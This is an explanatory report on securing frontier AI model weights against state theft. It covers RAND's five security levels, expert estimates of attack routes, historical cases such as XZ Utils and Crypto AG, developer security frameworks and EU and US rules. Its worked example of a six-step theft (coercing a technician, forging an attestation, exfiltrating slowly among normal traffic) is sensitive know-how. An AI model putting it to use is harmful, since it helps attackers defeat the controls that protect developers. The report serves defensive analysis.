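RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, match its five attacker grades. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Encryption and keys | Hardware and isolation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | At least 128-bit encryption, on a best-effort basis | Ordinary cloud data centres and access controls | Basic security training |
| SL2 | 256-bit encryption; keys in a key management system | Weights on servers only, never on laptops | Regular training and mock phishing; security staff on call at all hours |
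| SL3 | Machines for weights and keys that no other organisation shares | A few central stores; interfaces that make copying hard | Background checks; screening every six months for people with access |
| SL4 | A key that the TEE generates and never releases | Separate servers, with hardware that limits their output | Vetting modelled on the programme for US nuclear-weapons staff; checks on investors |
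| SL5 | No way to recover a lost key | A network with no outside connection, or a tamper-proof device that runs the model without releasing its weights | Nobody works on the system alone; protection for people with sensitive access |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice. SL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders, so even authorised staff have to work through restricted interfaces or in a sealed room. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, at most 50 to enter the room, and at most 20 to copy the weights. It notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work would break these rules, because it gives the user all the weights.

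SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four and SL5 eight, because a state may be ready to exploit several flaws that defenders don't know about.

RAND first asks for confidential computing at SL4, and only "when available". It also requires the TEE to withstand physical attack, and servers that TEE.fail or DDRop can break do not meet that condition.

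The SL4 limit on output is also hard to reconcile with a commercial service. RAND's example would let no more than 5% of the weights' size leave the protected servers each year. For a 2-terabyte file, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second. By the earlier estimate, one busy server sends out about 13 times as much in genuine answers. RAND says the threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits would prevent theft without much inconvenience, while others thought they would be useless and would harm legitimate work.

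RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. Its measures include:

- allowing at most 50 gigabytes of data a month to leave the isolated network, with several people approving each transfer;
- using only software and hardware from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers;
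- keeping to the security rules even if the service goes down and engineers cannot repair it quickly.

The monthly allowance of 50 gigabytes already looks generous, because a thief who could use all of it could remove a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model in ten months.

RAND concluded that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible". Some of the equipment does not exist, and a company would probably need help from national security agencies to put all the measures in place. None of the measures requires a scientific breakthrough, but some of the work could take years.

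### How likely is each route to work?

RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation was to succeed by each route and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the likelihood ranges that some of those scores represent.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff, for example into revealing a password | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
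| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing, persuading or threatening staff | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a trained spy hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Exploiting a bug in the access control software | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Exploiting a flaw in its encryption or login methods | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
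| Using a backdoor that someone built into it | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% |

Each figure is the experts' estimate of the chance that a single operation would bring the attacker closer to the weights, not that it would steal them. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1. A frontier developer should do better, but a leading cyber power can run many operations.

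The pattern is more useful than the exact numbers. The experts thought that even the strongest states were less likely to succeed by attacking the encryption than by recruiting an employee. The estimates for encryption may now be too low, because they predate the weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026, but the estimates for bribery and threats were already close to the maximum.

### How states get round encryption

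Encryption depends on ordinary programs, and those programs have bugs, some of which their developers don't know about. OpenSSL, which many servers use to encrypt their connections, had 21 high-severity flaws in the nine years of records that RAND examined. An earlier flaw, Heartbleed, let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which sometimes contained its private key, so the key could leak even though the cipher was sound. Attackers reportedly used Heartbleed for months before its disclosure in 2014. RAND expects capable attackers to know of several such unreported flaws at any time.

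A state can also tamper with a product before the customer receives it. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. They had it weaken many of the machines, which let the agencies read messages that customers had encrypted as instructed.

Attackers can also get in through open-source software. In 2024 an engineer noticed that remote logins were taking half a second too long, and found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. A volunteer had added it after spending about two years earning the project's trust. As in the LiteLLM attack, a valid signature would not have protected users. An outside engineer would have been much less likely to find such a backdoor in closed-source firmware.

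An implant is hidden software or hardware that an attacker leaves in a system for later use. RAND cites press reports from 2013 that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants. Some implants are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

Implants can also reach machines with no internet connection. The Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, and later reporting credited an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence with getting it inside. SL5 therefore combines its isolated network with weekly inspections of every device for drill holes, replaced cables and unfamiliar parts.

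An attacker needs only brief physical access to a server to use the interposers described earlier. Breaking in by force is cruder and does not take a state. In 2007, masked thieves raided a Chicago data centre that robbers had already hit. Encryption works well against such plain burglary.

RAND describes how a recruiter can coerce an employee who has done nothing wrong. The recruiter asks for a small favour that seems harmless, such as a copy of one file, and then threatens to expose the employee for doing it. Some states threaten relatives. Russia allegedly told Ukrainian intelligence officers that it would kill their families unless they spied for it. Other employees spy willingly and can stay hidden for a long time. Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who opposed US policy in Central America, spied for Cuba for well over a decade.

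A state can also put pressure on the company as a whole. An investor might propose a partnership that gives another organisation legitimate access, and the company might never learn who was behind the investment. This is why SL4 includes checks on investors.

### One possible theft

A state is likely to combine several routes of attack. In the example below, the developer encrypts its weights, runs the model in TEEs and releases keys only to machines on an approved list.

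| Step | What the attackers do | Defence they defeat | What could still stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threaten a data-centre technician | Background checks | A colleague who reports a change in behaviour |
| 2 | Have the technician tamper with an approved server and extract its attestation key | Memory encryption; the list of approved machines | Tamper seals, cameras and a second person at every repair |
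| 3 | Enter the network through an unknown flaw and find an encrypted copy of the weights | Access controls | Fewer copies; a decoy file that triggers an alarm |
| 4 | Send the key service a false attestation and receive the data key | Attestation | An alert for a key request that matches no server restart |
| 5 | Send the encrypted file out slowly among normal traffic | Monitoring of outgoing data | A limit on output that the hardware enforces |
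| 6 | Decrypt the file on their own computers | None; they have the key | Nothing |

The attackers have to get through five steps without being noticed, none of which involves breaking AES. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the whole operation has a 33% chance. If a strict output limit cuts the chance at step 5 to 10%, the total falls to 4%. A state can try again, and three independent attempts at step 5 would raise the total to 11%, but each failure gives the security team another chance to notice.

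The measures in the last column are also less certain to work than they look. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of cases where a court convicted an employee of removing information. In almost 40% of them, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, but in more than 60% apparently nobody had. Many of RAND's experts considered decoy files ineffective.

### What developers say they can resist

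Anthropic has been unusually specific about the attackers it does not plan for. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. The third level, ASL-3, includes protection against the theft of weights. Anthropic first applied it to Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it put one of a state's most promising routes outside the standard's scope. It also made ASL-3 narrower than RAND's SL3, which is meant to cover insiders.

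The controls that Anthropic had planned for ASL-3 in October 2024 otherwise resemble SL3:

- access to weights that is temporary and needs a colleague's approval, a stated reason and a hardware key;
- research tools that work without direct access to the weights;
- fake model weights, to catch intruders who open them;
- regular searches of its offices for listening devices.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It had planned to define stricter levels and meet them before building more dangerous models. It now said that some of those safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and quoted RAND's judgement on SL5 as an example. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic's security goals are now public targets instead of firm commitments. This is more candid than defining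 a weak standard and claiming to meet it, which Anthropic says it considered. It also lets the company keep building more capable models before it can protect them from the strongest states.

Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it may one day be a target for the world's best-resourced attackers. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It is also funding "moonshot" research into unusual ways of protecting its systems, and had started two such projects by April 2026. The public roadmap leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but makes progress hard for outsiders to judge.

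Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. The February 2025 version recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. None of these recommendations reached SL5, and they don't show what level Google had achieved.

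OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 instead committed the company to halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Constantin reports that an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs OpenAI's corporate security and that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board. Anthropic has an advisory council that includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Such people know how states operate, which SL4 requires of a security team, but their presence is not enough to tell which attacks the companies could withstand.

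One outside assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, rates the frontier companies at roughly SL3, enough to disrupt criminals and insiders but not states. Even that rating may be too high. The same essay describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, through access the company had given to a contractor. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but a company at SL3 should be able to control who its contractors let in.

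RAND considers government help necessary for SL5, but the companies may not be able to count on much of it yet. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

### What the rules require

The European Union's rules are the most detailed. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Under its safety and security chapter, developers agree to:

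- keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys in a security chip called a trusted platform module;
- decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off;
- use confidential computing with attested TEEs "as appropriate".

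A developer may replace any of these with another measure that achieves the same purpose. It also chooses which attackers to defend against, but must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others it expects. A developer that expects state spies should therefore include them, but the code does not set a level of protection comparable to SL4 or SL5. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

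American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from theft by people inside or outside the company. A developer with modest protection can comply by describing it accurately. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

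The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a state could copy a model and study it quietly without triggering a report. Anthropic's (2026) proposal for a national law would close this gap by counting any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as an incident. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes that developers secure their whole development environment against internal and external threats, and publish a general description of their security programme.

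The White House accord of September 2026 could set a common minimum standard for companies' internal controls. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, and the standards are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary and would address theft only if the standards cover access to weights and the auditors test those controls.

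### Can a system in daily use hold out?

Some of RAND's experts thought the measures in SL3 would be enough against everyone. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The pessimists can point out that outsiders have obtained secret hacking tools from both the NSA and the CIA, which have far more experience guarding secrets than any AI company. Like model weights, those tools were files that many people needed for their work.

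The risk of theft also accumulates over time. If a state has a 20% chance of stealing a model in any one year, it has a 67% chance over five years. A developer that wants an 85% chance of keeping its weights secure for two years must hold the yearly risk below 8%. If three states are trying independently, the risk from each must stay below 3%. Nobody can measure risks that small, because the most important attacks are those the defenders don't know about.

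Pessimists also doubt that companies would accept the lost business. An isolated network is of little use to a company that sells its model's answers over the internet, and a company that refuses to break its security rules during an outage will lose customers to a competitor that breaks them. Companies would probably adopt weaker measures and describe them as equivalent.

The case for trying is that weights lose value quickly, so a developer may need to protect them for only a year or two. At SL4's example limit of 100 gigabytes a year, sending out a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model would take five years, and the model would be out of date by then. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the higher levels also require guards, searches and a ban on personal devices.

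Redesigned hardware could do more to prevent theft. RAND proposes a device like a hardware security module that would hold the weights, run the model and have no command for releasing the weights. Companies that issue the internet's security certificates already guard their most important keys this way. Intruders can still misuse keys without removing them from the hardware, as happened in 2011 when intruders used the systems of the Dutch company DigiNotar to issue hundreds of false certificates. For a model, that would be a much better outcome than theft, because an intruder could use the model until someone noticed but could not take the weights.

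In 2024 RAND knew of no tamper-proof module for AI weights. A large model needs many chips that exchange data quickly, and RAND leaves open how they would share weights safely, or how to stop the weights leaking out through repeated training requests. The required strength is also unclear, because RAND asks for a casing that meets level 6 of FIPS 140-3, a standard with only four levels. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted in 2026 still listed such a module as something to develop, and ranked it eighth in importance.

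Gekker and colleagues ranked a national deterrence strategy first. Deterrence means persuading other states that they would lose more than they gained by stealing or sabotaging a model, so it is not a technical defence. They argue that no single company can handle the threat from states, and they want governments to share secret intelligence about attackers, help vet staff and pay for protection that makes no commercial sense for one firm. Several of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers but could not sell deterrence. Deterrence depends on good monitoring, because threats work only if the victim can detect a theft and identify the thief. Government help would make it harder for a company to keep its weights from that government.

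The pessimists have the better argument about a popular model that runs on thousands of internet-connected servers, at least until the new hardware exists. Their argument is weaker for an unreleased model or an archived checkpoint, because a few people can use those on an isolated network. For these, a delay of two years is a realistic goal.

A state that cannot get the weights may instead seek the methods used to create them. Protecting those methods from the strongest attackers would disrupt a company even more than protecting the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this could require rooms shielded against stray radio signals and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

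### Has it already happened?

According to the International AI Safety Report, no theft of a frontier model's weights, by a state or anyone else, had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Several breaches that became public in 2026 involved access keys, copied answers or unauthorised use of a model, none of which amounts to copying the weights.

This silence is weak evidence of safety. For the public to learn that a state had stolen a model, the company would have to detect the theft, someone would have to identify the state, and the company or a government would have to disclose it. Each of these could easily fail:

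- **Detection.** RAND notes that most long-running intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.
- **Identification.** Investigators may lack the evidence, as Microsoft did when it tried to find out how Storm-0558 had obtained its key.
- **Disclosure.** A company may fear for its share price, and a government may not want to reveal how it found out. SB 53 does not require a report unless someone has died or been hurt.

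If a theft becomes public only after three steps, each with an even chance of happening, the public would learn of one theft in eight. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that a state had stolen a frontier model should lower that estimate only to about 18% after hearing of no theft.
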